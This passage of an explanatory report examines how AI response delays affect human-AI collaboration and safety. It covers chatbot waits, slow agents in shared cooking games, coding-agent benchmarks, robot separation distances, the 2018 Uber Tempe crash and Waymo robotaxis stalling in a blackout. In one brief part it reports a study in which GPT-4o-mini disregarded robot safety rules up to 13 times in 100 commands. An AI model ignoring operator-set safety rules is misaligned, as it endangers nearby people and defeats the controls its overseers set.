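Maslych and colleagues also tested whether a signal during the wait would help. In some conversations the character touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see", and in others a loading icon turned above its head with a processing sound. The thinking gesture made delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds seem shorter, but didn't otherwise significantly improve people's opinion of the character. The loading icon made no significant difference.

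The best way to signal a delay may depend on the task. In one experiment, people gave commands to a robot arm over a video link, and the arm paused for 10 seconds before moving a can. People thought it responded faster if a row of lights filled up during the pause than if it gave no signal, but tapping its fingers and saying "um" didn't help overall. When other participants chatted with the robot about the weather, both kinds of signal made the wait seem shorter.

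Signals like these show the person that the machine has received their input and is working, which is useful in a shared task too. But they only change how the wait feels. They don't make the machine act sooner, so if an AI cook is slow to take soup off the heat, the soup keeps cooking.

### What people do about the delay

A person with a slow AI partner can wait, repeat the request, do the job themselves or stop asking. These reactions affect the work very differently, and researchers have measured only some of them.

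The best data on this show that people are less likely to ask a second question after a long wait. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. Because hard questions also take longer to answer, they isolated the effect of slowness by using days when a model was slow for everyone because its provider was busy. Doubling the wait for the first answers lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Most of the loss came from the longest waits. In the slowest tenth of conversations, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, the chance was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth.

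Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. A typical reply took only 6 seconds, and most of the drop occurred between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth. The effect is small in both data sets, and some people may have stopped because they had what they needed. Chatbot users can also easily leave, while people cooking with an agent still have orders to fill after they stop asking it for help.

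In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, delays of up to 20 seconds had no significant effect on how many requests people sent or how often they copied the model's text. However, the software locked the controls during each delay, so people couldn't resend the request, change it or start over. The experiment therefore shows that people will wait 20 seconds when they have no other option in the chat. Some participants said they adapted by putting more into each request, but there was no significant difference in the logs. Only five said they used the time productively, for example by planning their next question.

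Repeated requests and takeovers matter more in a shared kitchen, but there is much less evidence about them. The main results from Liu and colleagues cover scores, moves and preferences, but not how often the volunteers repeated a command or gave up on the agent and did its job. The low scores in Partition are at most an indirect sign that people in the other kitchens were covering for slow agents.

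Players who repeat a command or do the task themselves could make a slow agent even less useful. If a player says "one more" and nothing happens, they may say it again a few seconds later, and the agent then has to work out whether they want one more onion or two. If the player chops the onion instead, the agent's plan goes out of date. These cases would be simple to count in a game that already records every command and move, and the count would show how much of the burden of delay falls on the person.

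### Evidence that slower can be better

There is some evidence that people like a chatbot more when it responds more slowly. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, 240 participants used a chatbot for writing tasks or for help with giving advice. Those who waited 2 seconds for each answer to begin rated the answers' thoughtfulness 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. Usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9 seconds. GPT-4o wrote the answers in every group, so the longer waits did not involve any extra reasoning.

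Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. In interviews for *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who saw a chatbot display its thinking also tended to regard the time it took as effort to understand their feelings or come up with a good suggestion.

The benefit is modest, however. The difference in thoughtfulness was about a third of a point, and the delay had no significant effect on trust, frustration or whether the answers met expectations. About 14% of those who commented on the delay worried that something was wrong with the system, most often after the longest waits.

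The effect may also disappear when people choose between answers. Chen and colleagues found no sign that slower answers won more votes on compar:IA. Their estimate of the effect of doubling the time ranges from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4. This is compatible with the laboratory result, because the laboratory delay came before the first word, whereas the website recorded the time to finish the whole answer.

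Chen and colleagues did find a large penalty for answers that appeared all at once. To save money, the website sometimes showed a stored answer instead of generating a new one, and the stored text usually filled the screen in about 0.3 seconds. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually but only 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the text superficial or incorrect when it appeared at once. The researchers can't tell whether people thought less work had gone into the instant answers or simply found gradual text easier to follow. Either way, the result is a reason to show text at a readable pace, but not to make people wait for it.

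A delay might also give people time to think. Brinck and Stedtler, in *Frictional Design in Human-Robot Interaction*, analyzed videos of five people who played tic-tac-toe with Epi under the 10-second delay. Epi held the ball just above the board before placing it. During the pauses, players leaned back and looked into the distance, then leaned forward again and paid closer attention to the board. Some tried new strategies. Brinck and Stedtler argue that the pauses encouraged reflection. But they left out the session of one player who showed signs of freezing under stress, so their argument is based on four people. They were also looking for a positive effect, and players may try new strategies over eight rounds even without a delay.

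### Why a pause is different when both are acting

In all the experiments where a pause of several seconds helped, nothing got worse during the pause. An email draft is as useful after 20 seconds as after 2, and a tic-tac-toe board doesn't change until the next player moves. In such tasks, people can treat the delay as information about the quality of the answer, which isn't practical in a kitchen that keeps running while they wait.

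A chatbot user knows to wait after sending a question, and a pulsing cursor confirms that an answer is on the way, but someone working alongside an agent has to decide what to do next while it thinks. If the agent's cook is standing still, it may be planning, stuck or waiting for the person to do something. The person has to guess which, and a wrong guess leads to both of them doing the same job or neither doing it.

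Physical coordination also needs much faster feedback than conversation. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* cites research that distinguishes conversational tasks, where short pauses can feel natural, from control tasks such as dragging and scrolling. In control tasks, people need to see a response within about 200 milliseconds to feel in control. Short delays can even affect the quality of people's thinking. In a study of interactive charts, an extra 500 milliseconds per action led people to explore less of the data and make fewer or poorer observations.

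In a shared task, people can welcome a delay at one point and find it unacceptable at another. A person planning a menu with an agent might welcome a 9-second pause before it suggests a dish. If the two are carrying a pot together, the same pause in the agent's grip or movement would be unacceptable.

### Partners that are too fast

An agent can also be a poor partner if it reacts faster than a person would. In the Disney experiment, the robot could respond in 0.03 seconds, but people rated it better with an added delay. Pan, Knoop and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to apply their normal social expectations to a robot whose timing is like a person's. Participants also found the robot more discomforting when its arm moved at an average of 0.69 meters per second than when it averaged 0.37. Their own average was 0.64.

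A person working with a very fast partner has no time to see what it is about to do. During the handovers, people often adjusted the position of the ring just as the robot was about to grasp it, which they could do because they saw the hand coming. If an agent in a kitchen changes direction several times a second, its partner can't plan around it in the same way, even if each change is sensible. The experiments haven't tested this directly, and the handover study measured impressions, not dropped rings or lost time.

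Fast replies can also lead people to mistake a human for a chatbot. Chen and colleagues describe a field experiment in which customer service staff used AI to help them answer. Customers who had just seen a chatbot fail to understand them took very quick replies as a sign that they were still talking to a chatbot, and their mood worsened.

These findings don't justify building slow agents. The Disney robot's designers could choose a reaction time of a quarter of a second only because the robot was able to react that quickly, and its arm kept tracking the ring as it moved. They could not have chosen that timing with a language model that needs four seconds to select a move.

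## Why do slow partners lose a shared view of the task?

Two people cooking together in a game rarely have to discuss who will take the soup off the heat. Each can see the pot and the other cook, and assumes the other has seen the same things. Their shared world model consists of such assumptions, and some last much longer than others. An assumption about the recipe holds for the whole game, but one about a partner's next move can become wrong within a second.

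In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) use the term "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and rely on each other to share. One of their examples is a piano duet. The players can agree on the piece beforehand, but to match each other's tempo and loudness and come in at the right time, they have to update their common ground from moment to moment. A slow agent can agree on a task in advance but has trouble keeping up with these updates during the work.

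In team research, a "shared mental model" is the members' common understanding of how the task works and who does what. A team can build much of this before the work starts, for instance by agreeing that one cook chops and the other serves. Delay does little damage to an agreement like that, but far more to the partners' knowledge of things that change during the task, such as who is holding the last plate.

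### How partners keep track of each other

Partners update this knowledge by watching each other, exchanging messages and predicting what the other will do.

Clark and Brennan describe two phases by which a message becomes common ground. One person presents it, and the other then gives evidence of having understood it. The evidence may be an "okay", a fitting next turn, or continued attention. In a kitchen, it can also be an action. If a player types "I'll get the plate" and the agent's cook turns to the onions, the player can assume that the agent understood. People stop looking for evidence once they think the message has been understood well enough for their current purpose, a threshold Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion.

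A slow agent supplies this evidence late, when it may be hard to interpret. Suppose the player types "I'll get the plate" and, three seconds later, "Can you do the onions?" An "okay" one second after that could be a reply to either message.

How much a delay matters also depends on the medium. In email, nobody expects an immediate reply, so a delay that would ruin a conversation goes unnoticed. Face to face, a silence can mislead. Clark and Brennan give the extreme example of Romeo, who kills himself because the drugged Juliet does not respond. In a shared kitchen, a person can see a slow agent's cook a few steps away and expects it to respond like someone in the room, but its answers come several seconds late.

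### Why certainty is out of reach

Computer scientists have worked out how much partners can know about each other's knowledge when they depend on messages. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe a series of levels. Take the fact that the agent is fetching a plate. At the first level, E, both partners know it. At the second, E², both know that both know it. Common knowledge, C, requires every level at once:

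C = E and E² and E³ and so on, without end

The two generals problem illustrates the difficulty. Two generals are camped on opposite hills and will win only if they attack together. They communicate by a messenger who may be captured on the way. If the first general sends "attack at dawn", he won't attack until he knows that the message has arrived. The second general sends a confirmation, but then he needs to know that it has arrived. Each message adds at most one level to what the generals know about each other's knowledge.

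No number of messages is enough to guarantee that the two generals attack together. Suppose a plan could guarantee it with some number of messages. Whoever sends the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the two always attack together under this plan, the other general must attack whether or not it arrives, so the last message was unnecessary. The same reasoning removes each earlier message until none are left, but then the second general would never have heard of the plan.

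Uncertain delay causes the same problem even if every message arrives. Suppose an agent's message, "I have the plate", reaches the person's screen either at once or after one second. The partners have no common clock, and neither can tell which happened.

1. The agent can be sure that the person has the message only after one second.
2. The person can't tell whether the message was fast or slow, so they have to wait a second after reading it before they can be sure that the agent is sure.
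3. The message may have taken a second to arrive, so the agent has to allow two seconds before it can rely on step 2.

Each further round adds another second, so the partners never complete the series. If the longest possible delay is four seconds, each round takes four. An exact shared clock would solve the problem, because the partners could agree to treat the message as known one second after its timestamp. But real clocks always differ slightly, and Halpern and Moses conclude that practical systems cannot attain common knowledge in the strict sense.

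People can avoid long chains of confirmation when they witness something together. If two cooks look at each other as one of them takes the last plate, neither needs to send a message about it. A slow agent weakens this method too. Its cook may be standing beside the plates, but the person can't tell whether the agent last observed the kitchen before or after the plate was gone.

### Agreement that is good enough

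Partners can often manage with less than common knowledge. *Common Knowledge Revisited*, a later paper on the same problem, argues that the generals can attack within a fixed time, ε, of each other if every message is guaranteed to arrive within ε. If messages are certain to arrive but may take any length of time, both generals will eventually attack. If messages can get lost, the generals can't even be sure of attacking within ε of each other.

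An agent's ε depends on its slowest responses, not its average one. If the agent always responds within one second, a person can plan around it in any task that tolerates a one-second mismatch, such as putting a plate on the counter for the other cook to pick up.

Halpern and Moses also argue that partners can safely act as if they had common knowledge as long as nothing they come across will contradict that assumption. Most everyday cooperation probably works this way. Two cooks, for example, act as though they fully agree and rarely find out otherwise. People working with a slow agent discover more often that the assumption is wrong.

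### One soup and two plates

In an invented example, a soup is ready at 0 seconds and will burn at 25 seconds. The agent takes four seconds to choose a move and write a message based on what it sees, about as long as the slowest agent in Liu and colleagues' kitchen. It doesn't look at the kitchen again until it has finished.

| Time | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Finishes chopping | Sees that the soup is ready and nobody has a plate; starts to reason |
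| 1 s | Sees the agent's cook standing still and goes for a plate | Still reasoning |
| 3 s | Picks up a plate and heads for the pot | Still reasoning |
| 4 s | Is on the way to the pot | Sends "I'll plate the soup" and goes for a plate; looks again and sees the person carrying one |
| 5 s | Reads the message, puts the plate down and goes to chop an onion | Reasoning about the kitchen at 4 s |
| 6 s | Is chopping | Its cook picks up a second plate and stops |
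| 8 s | Is chopping | Decides that the person is serving the soup, so its cook puts the plate down and leaves; looks again and sees nobody at the pot |
| 10 s | Notices that nobody is at the pot, but waits in case the agent comes back | Reasoning about the kitchen at 8 s |
| 12 s | Gives up waiting and goes to the pot | Decides to serve the soup and goes to the pot |
| 13 s | Blocks the agent's cook | Its cook blocks the person |

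Every decision the agent made was reasonable given what it last saw, and so were the person's guesses. But the soup is still in the pot, and more than half the time before the fire starts has passed.

Four kinds of failure occur. The partners duplicate work when both fetch a plate for the same soup. The agent's message is outdated when it appears, because the person already has a plate, and it does more harm than sending nothing. From second 8 to second 12, each partner leaves the soup to the other. Finally, they collide because both correct the mistake at the same moment, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. People usually solve this within a second or two because one waits, but this agent needs another four seconds to notice that it is in the way.

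If the agent had responded in one second, its message would have appeared just as the person was setting off for the plates, and the person could have stayed at the chopping board.

### ROAR: four slow players on one team

In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how delay affected a team made up entirely of AI players in a shooting game. In the cooperative level, four players have five minutes to collect coins in an arena where gun turrets fire at them. Their score, from 0 to 1, depends almost entirely on the share of the coins they collect. The same model controlled all four players but chose each player's actions separately, using only what that player could see. The players couldn't send messages, and the researchers switched off the models' extended thinking.

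In the turn-based version, the game waited for all four players at each step. In the real-time version, it advanced every 250 milliseconds, roughly a person's simple reaction time, or every 40 milliseconds, a common rate in robotics. A player with no new action stood still. The researchers also wrote a simple rule-based bot that used information available to the models and had the same controls.

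| Player | Median response time | Team: turn-based | Team: 250 ms | Team: 40 ms | Alone: turn-based | Alone: 250 ms | Alone: 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.24 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.46 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.86 s | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.30 s | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
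| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.21 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Rule-based bot | about 0 s | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Gemini-3.1 Pro was by far the best player in the team game when the game waited for responses, but in real time it did worse than two smaller models that responded in a fraction of a second. The bot beat every language model in real time, though its own score barely changed between the two versions.

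Much of the drop, however, has causes other than the loss of a shared view. In ROAR, each answer controls a player for only one update, and then the player stands still until the next answer. With a response time of 3.24 seconds, a player acts in about one update in 13 at the slower rate and one in 81 at the faster one. Players without teammates also lost most of their points. Some decisions seem to have been out of date by the time they took effect. The share of Gemini-3.1 Pro's shots that hit a target fell from 82% in the turn-based game to 23% with updates every 40 milliseconds, probably because many targets had moved.

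An experiment in the paper's appendix gives better evidence about teams. Wang and colleagues added a fixed delay to the answers of one model, Qwen-3.5 27B, while the game updated every 250 milliseconds.

| Added delay | Team score | Score alone | Updates with a new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.31 | 74% |
| 0.25 s | 0.15 | 0.28 | 49% |
| 1 s | 0.09 | 0.21 | 20% |
| 3 s | 0.02 | 0.14 | 8% |

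With three seconds of delay added, the lone player kept 45% of its score, but the team kept only 11%. Nothing else changed, so the delay must have caused these drops. The team's larger drop suggests that slow players do more harm in a team than alone. The two levels had different coin targets, though, so some of the gap may come from the tasks themselves.

A team can share a single view of the task if one model receives all four players' observations and controls them all. This central control improved cooperation when the game waited for the model to respond. But the model had more input to process and more output to generate, and the median response time for Gemini-3.1 Pro rose from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds. The advantage was much smaller at 250 milliseconds per update, and at 40 milliseconds it disappeared or reversed. Central control prevents players from having conflicting views of the task,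 but they can still all act on the same outdated view. Adding memory and several steps of reasoning had much the same effect on Gemini-3.1 Pro, with a small benefit at 250 milliseconds and a loss at 40.

Delay hurt weak models less in the levels where players fought each other, because their opponents were slow too, whereas nobody on a cooperative team gains from a partner's delay. In a free-for-all, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.54 in the turn-based game to 0.33 at 40 milliseconds, while a small Qwen model's rose slightly from 0.09 to 0.12.

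### What happens when people work over a slow network

People dealt with delayed partners long before language models existed, because shared whiteboards and other group software send every action over a network. In *The effects of network delays on group work in real-time groupware*, Gutwin (2001) studied how closely coordinated work is affected by latency and by jitter, the variation in latency that makes a partner's pointer move jerkily. When people repeated a single type of interaction under controlled conditions, even small delays significantly increased their errors and completion times. Gutwin notes that people doing real tasks can often adapt.

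Knowing about the delay helps people. Gutwin, Benford and colleagues, in *Revealing delay in collaborative environments*, added on-screen markers showing whether there was a delay, how long it was and what effect it had. In two experiments, these markers significantly reduced errors in some shared activities. Gutwin and Penner drew a trail behind a partner's pointer to show its recent path. As jitter grew, the trail made people much better at interpreting the partner's gestures and more confident.

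The same idea could work with an AI partner. In the soup example, a label such as "based on the kitchen 4 seconds ago" might have stopped the person from putting down the plate. But a slow agent differs somewhat from a slow network, where both people see old information about each other and can react as soon as it arrives. With a slow agent, only the agent's view is old, so the person may not realize there is anything to adapt to, especially as the agent's cook moves smoothly once it has a plan.

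### Watching, telling and predicting

Earlier research had linked more communication in human-AI teams to stronger shared mental models and better performance. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of messages in a real-time burger-cooking game, where 68 people worked with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. Participants were split into four groups: both partners could send messages, only the person could, only the agent could, or neither could. Everyone played with two versions of the agent, one of which also tried to work out the person's habits and plans.

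| Who could send messages | Average best score, basic agent | Average best score, agent that modeled the person |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 164 | 165 |
| Agent only | 169 | 170 |
| Person only | 176 | 169 |
| Neither | 177 | 181 |

Teams scored highest when they couldn't send messages and lowest when both the person and the agent could. People had to click a button to send a message, and most sent fewer than one per game on average. They said that messaging added to their workload and that the agent's messages were hard to follow while cooking. They also said they paid more attention to what the agent's cook was doing than to its messages. But some found the messages useful for avoiding jobs the agent had already taken on.

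Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the response time, so the result doesn't measure the effect of delay. The groups had only 16 to 18 people each, and individual scores varied widely. But the result shows that even accurate messages have a drawback in a fast game, because reading them takes attention away from the kitchen. The agent that modeled its partner made people feel better understood, but it didn't significantly improve their best scores.

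*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) separated the three ways of keeping track of a partner. Both partners were language models, one controlling a robot and the other playing a human, and they did 1,000 household tasks together in a virtual home. The researchers tested four models with every combination of three aids: seeing what the other partner was doing when they were in the same room, pooling what they both knew about where objects were, and predicting the other's next action before choosing their own.

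Seeing the partner reduced unnecessary work for all four models. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share of unnecessary moves fell from 38% to 28%. Pooling knowledge about objects mainly saved time. It shortened tasks by 25% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with little change in success. But the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, completed 54% of the tasks with pooled knowledge alone, compared with 61% without any aid. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that it couldn't interpret changes in the house without information about who had made them.

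Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. The models seem to have left jobs undone because they predicted that the partner would do them, which is the same mistake that both cooks make between 8 and 12 seconds in the soup example. Prediction rarely increased duplicated work. The predictions were also often wrong. Even with full information about the house, the two Llama models named the wrong type of next action more than half the time.

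In the experiment, watching a partner worked better than predicting, but the aids were tested under ideal conditions, where partners pooled their knowledge instantly and without errors. A slow agent in a live kitchen sees its partner only once every few seconds, so delay weakens its best source of information. It then has to rely more on prediction, which worked worst in the experiment. A model designed for prediction might do better than a general language model prompted to predict.

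### Parallel work on outdated code

Partners can also lose their shared view in work that takes minutes or hours. When two programmers, or two coding agents, start from the same code and work separately, each one's picture of the code becomes more outdated as the other makes changes. How fast either can respond hardly matters if neither hears from the other until both have finished.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes two agents working on a program that looks up prices in a database. One agent makes the program faster by keeping copies of recent prices, and changes the existing update function so that it deletes a copy when the price changes. The second agent adds a function that updates many prices at once. This function writes straight to the database because there were no copies when the second agent started. Each change works on its own, and the two combine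 without any warning. But when the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the program still reports 100 because the old copy was not deleted.

Xia, Wu and Park's benchmark, STALE, measures such failures by counting tests that pass with each change alone but fail with both together. They first used 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a large web framework, and had agents redo each change separately. Only one of the 834 runs produced such a failure. They then built tasks in which a script altered a Django function, for example by renaming it, while an agent wrote new code that used it. This time, 105 of 108 runs failed.

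These figures don't measure how often such failures happen in everyday work. The real changes had already been through review, where people may have removed conflicts, and the researchers designed the artificial tasks to cause conflicts. The tasks do show that a short update can repair most of the damage, since 89 of the 108 runs succeeded when the agent received a message describing the other change. That message was complete and accurate, and described a finished change. Xia and colleagues did not test messages that agents write while they are still working.

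*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did test that, by giving two coding agents different features to add to the same software. The agents worked in separate copies of the code but could message each other at any time. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since replaced by newer models, succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs. Messaging reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate.

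When the researchers examined 50 failures by hand, they attributed 42% to agents that had been told what their partner was doing but carried on as if they hadn't. Faster messages would not have helped those agents, because they already had the information. Timing was a smaller problem, though some messages came too late to affect a decision and some questions never got an answer.

Agents did better when they agreed on a plan early. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the edits clashed in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Khatua and colleagues found a significant reduction at seven of eight difficulty levels, so easier tasks probably don't explain the difference. But they did not assign agents to plan early, and the pairs that planned early may have coordinated better in other ways too.

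## When does a late response become a safety problem?

In a time-critical system, an answer that arrives after the deadline counts as wrong, even if its content is correct. A command to stop a robot arm is useless once the arm has hit someone, however well the agent understood the scene. Engineers who accept this argument treat response time as a safety requirement, and good judgment can't make up for missing it.

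In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to self-driving models. Before comparing benchmark scores, they measure how long each model takes to turn a camera image into a driving plan on the vehicle's own computer. They reject any model whose 95th-percentile time exceeds the deadline, regardless of its score.

The rule can exclude very capable models. On a driving benchmark scored from 0 to 100, DriveVA-5B had the top score, 91.2, but took a median of 947 milliseconds per plan on a workstation graphics card. DiffusionDrive scored 88.1 and took 85 milliseconds. A car at 45 mph travels 19 meters in 947 milliseconds and less than 2 meters in 85. When Huang and colleagues tried their procedure on a full-scale vehicle, the two highest-scoring candidates were too slow, and neither completed a trip. The model they selected instead passed four of its five trips.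 In simulation, SimLingo, a leading model, crashed on 80–90% of routes when the deadline was shorter than its latency.

More training on local data doesn't solve this. A model can learn to predict some changes during the delay, but it still acts on old observations. Huang and colleagues argue that the lowest risk it can reach therefore stays the same.

### Four routes to harm

A late response can lead to harm in four ways:

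1. The protective action comes too late, as when a robot starts braking after it has touched someone.
2. The agent carries out an outdated action, such as steering into a gap that has closed.
3. The default action is itself unsafe. A car that stops to wait for instructions may be blocking an ambulance.
4. A person relies on help that doesn't come, or has to take over without warning.

Faster thinking helps with all four, but the designer has other options. For example, the harm from an outdated plan depends on how the machine uses it. Huang and colleagues compare two rules for a car whose next plan is late. If the car keeps repeating its last steering command, its errors build up uncorrected. If it keeps following its last planned path, using fresh readings of its own motion, it can stay on that path, though the path may lead into a pedestrian who wasn't there when it was planned. Qiu and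 Schotten (2026), in *Steins;Gate Drive*, therefore attach conditions to a slow language model's driving plan that determine when the plan is valid and when the car must abandon it.

### How much room a slow robot needs

For robots that work near people, reaction time translates directly into distance. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, gives a rule for the minimum distance between a moving robot and a person. As *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* sets it out, the distance is

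S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped.
- S_r is how far the robot moves while it is still reacting.
- S_s is how far it moves while stopping.
- C allows for the person's reach.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses a simpler version based on speeds. With v_r for the robot's speed toward the person and v_h for the person's speed toward the robot, it is

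S = (v_r + v_h) × reaction time + (v_r/2 + v_h) × stopping time + C + Z_d + Z_r

The robot's speed is halved in the second part because a robot that brakes steadily covers half the distance it would at full speed.

If a person walks toward a robot at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves toward them at 0.5 m/s, the gap closes at 2.1 m/s, so each extra 0.1 second of reaction time adds 0.21 meters to the required distance. Halving the robot's speed only reduces this to 0.185 meters, because most of the closing speed comes from the person.

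Language models can take far longer than 0.1 second. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) timed several in a system for controlling a car. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google reasoning model since superseded, averaged 17.5 seconds per response and took 103.2 seconds at its slowest. The table below applies the formula to these times, assuming that the robot needs 0.3 seconds to stop and that reach and measurement errors add 0.2 meters.

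| Reaction time | Example | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Assumed fast controller | 1.0 m |
| 1 s | Assumed slower controller | 2.9 m |
| 4.16 s | Slow-model cook in Liu and colleagues' game | 9.5 m |
| 17.5 s | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, average | 37.5 m |
| 103.2 s | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, slowest response | 217 m |

A designer can't use the average response time here. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that two functional safety standards, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508, require reaction times to include the software's worst-case running time. For a model like this one, the worst case would be at least 103 seconds, with no guaranteed upper limit.

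According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, the 2025 standard for industrial robot applications, ISO 10218-2, now incorporates the content of ISO/TS 15066, including speed and separation monitoring. But ISO (2025) still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a separate document that complements the new standard.

A slow model can still work with a robot if something faster is responsible for stopping the robot. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) tested language models as the coordinator of a humanoid robot's skills. Their rules limit the robot to 30% of its top speed when a person is within 1 meter and require it to stop when the person is within 0.5 meters. They argue that a simple monitor can enforce such limits without a language model. The language model is for instructions that are hard to reduce to a number, such as not handing over a tool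 blade-first.

One of their rules is that the robot must stop moving within 500 milliseconds if the camera fails, a limit that allows for the round trip to a cloud server. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 meters in that time. Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Sol takes 1.3 seconds to start answering, more than twice the limit.

The main tests used text commands and made-up sensor readings, so they measured whether models obeyed the rules, not whether they would have stopped a real robot in time. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, completely disregarded a rule up to 13 times in a session of 100 commands, so it would have been unsafe even if it had responded faster. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash disregarded rules this way rarely or never.

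### The Tempe crash

In the best-documented fatal case, the delay was deliberate rather than caused by a slow model. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

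| Time before impact | How the software classified the woman | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, not in its path | It continued at about the same speed |
| 2.6 s | A bicycle, not in its path | It continued at about the same speed |
| 1.5 s | An unknown object, partly in its path | The software planned to steer around her |
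| 1.2 s | A bicycle, fully in its path | The software recognized an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 s | A bicycle, fully in its path | An alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | – | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 s after impact | – | The operator braked |

The sensors therefore detected the woman in time, but the software took 4.4 seconds to identify the danger. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

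Once the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for a second. Uber had added this pause because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve hard for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but she got no alert when it started. If the car could still avoid a crash after the pause, it would brake as hard as its software allowed. If it couldn't, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe.

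The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the pause's effect. The car was about 22 meters from the woman when the pause began. If it had immediately braked at the software's limit of 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 18 mph instead of 39. But the software also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Removing the pause alone would have made little difference because the software detected the danger so late and restricted braking so much.

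The alert also came too late to help. It sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, which is less than a person's simple reaction time. The operator had looked up about a second before impact, after looking down toward the center console for the previous 5 seconds. She had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. In a later test, a police officer driving the same car at night could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away.

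The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash because it assessed safety risks inadequately, oversaw operators ineffectively, and lacked measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that seems to work. The board attributed all three failures to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

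The statement of probable cause does not include delay, but in a separate finding the board concluded that withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. It also criticized Uber for switching off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

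### Robotaxis waiting for help

A blackout in San Francisco showed how stopping to request help can become dangerous. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

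More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. At least three got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City officials also complained that Waymo was slow to respond to them, taking almost an hour in one case.

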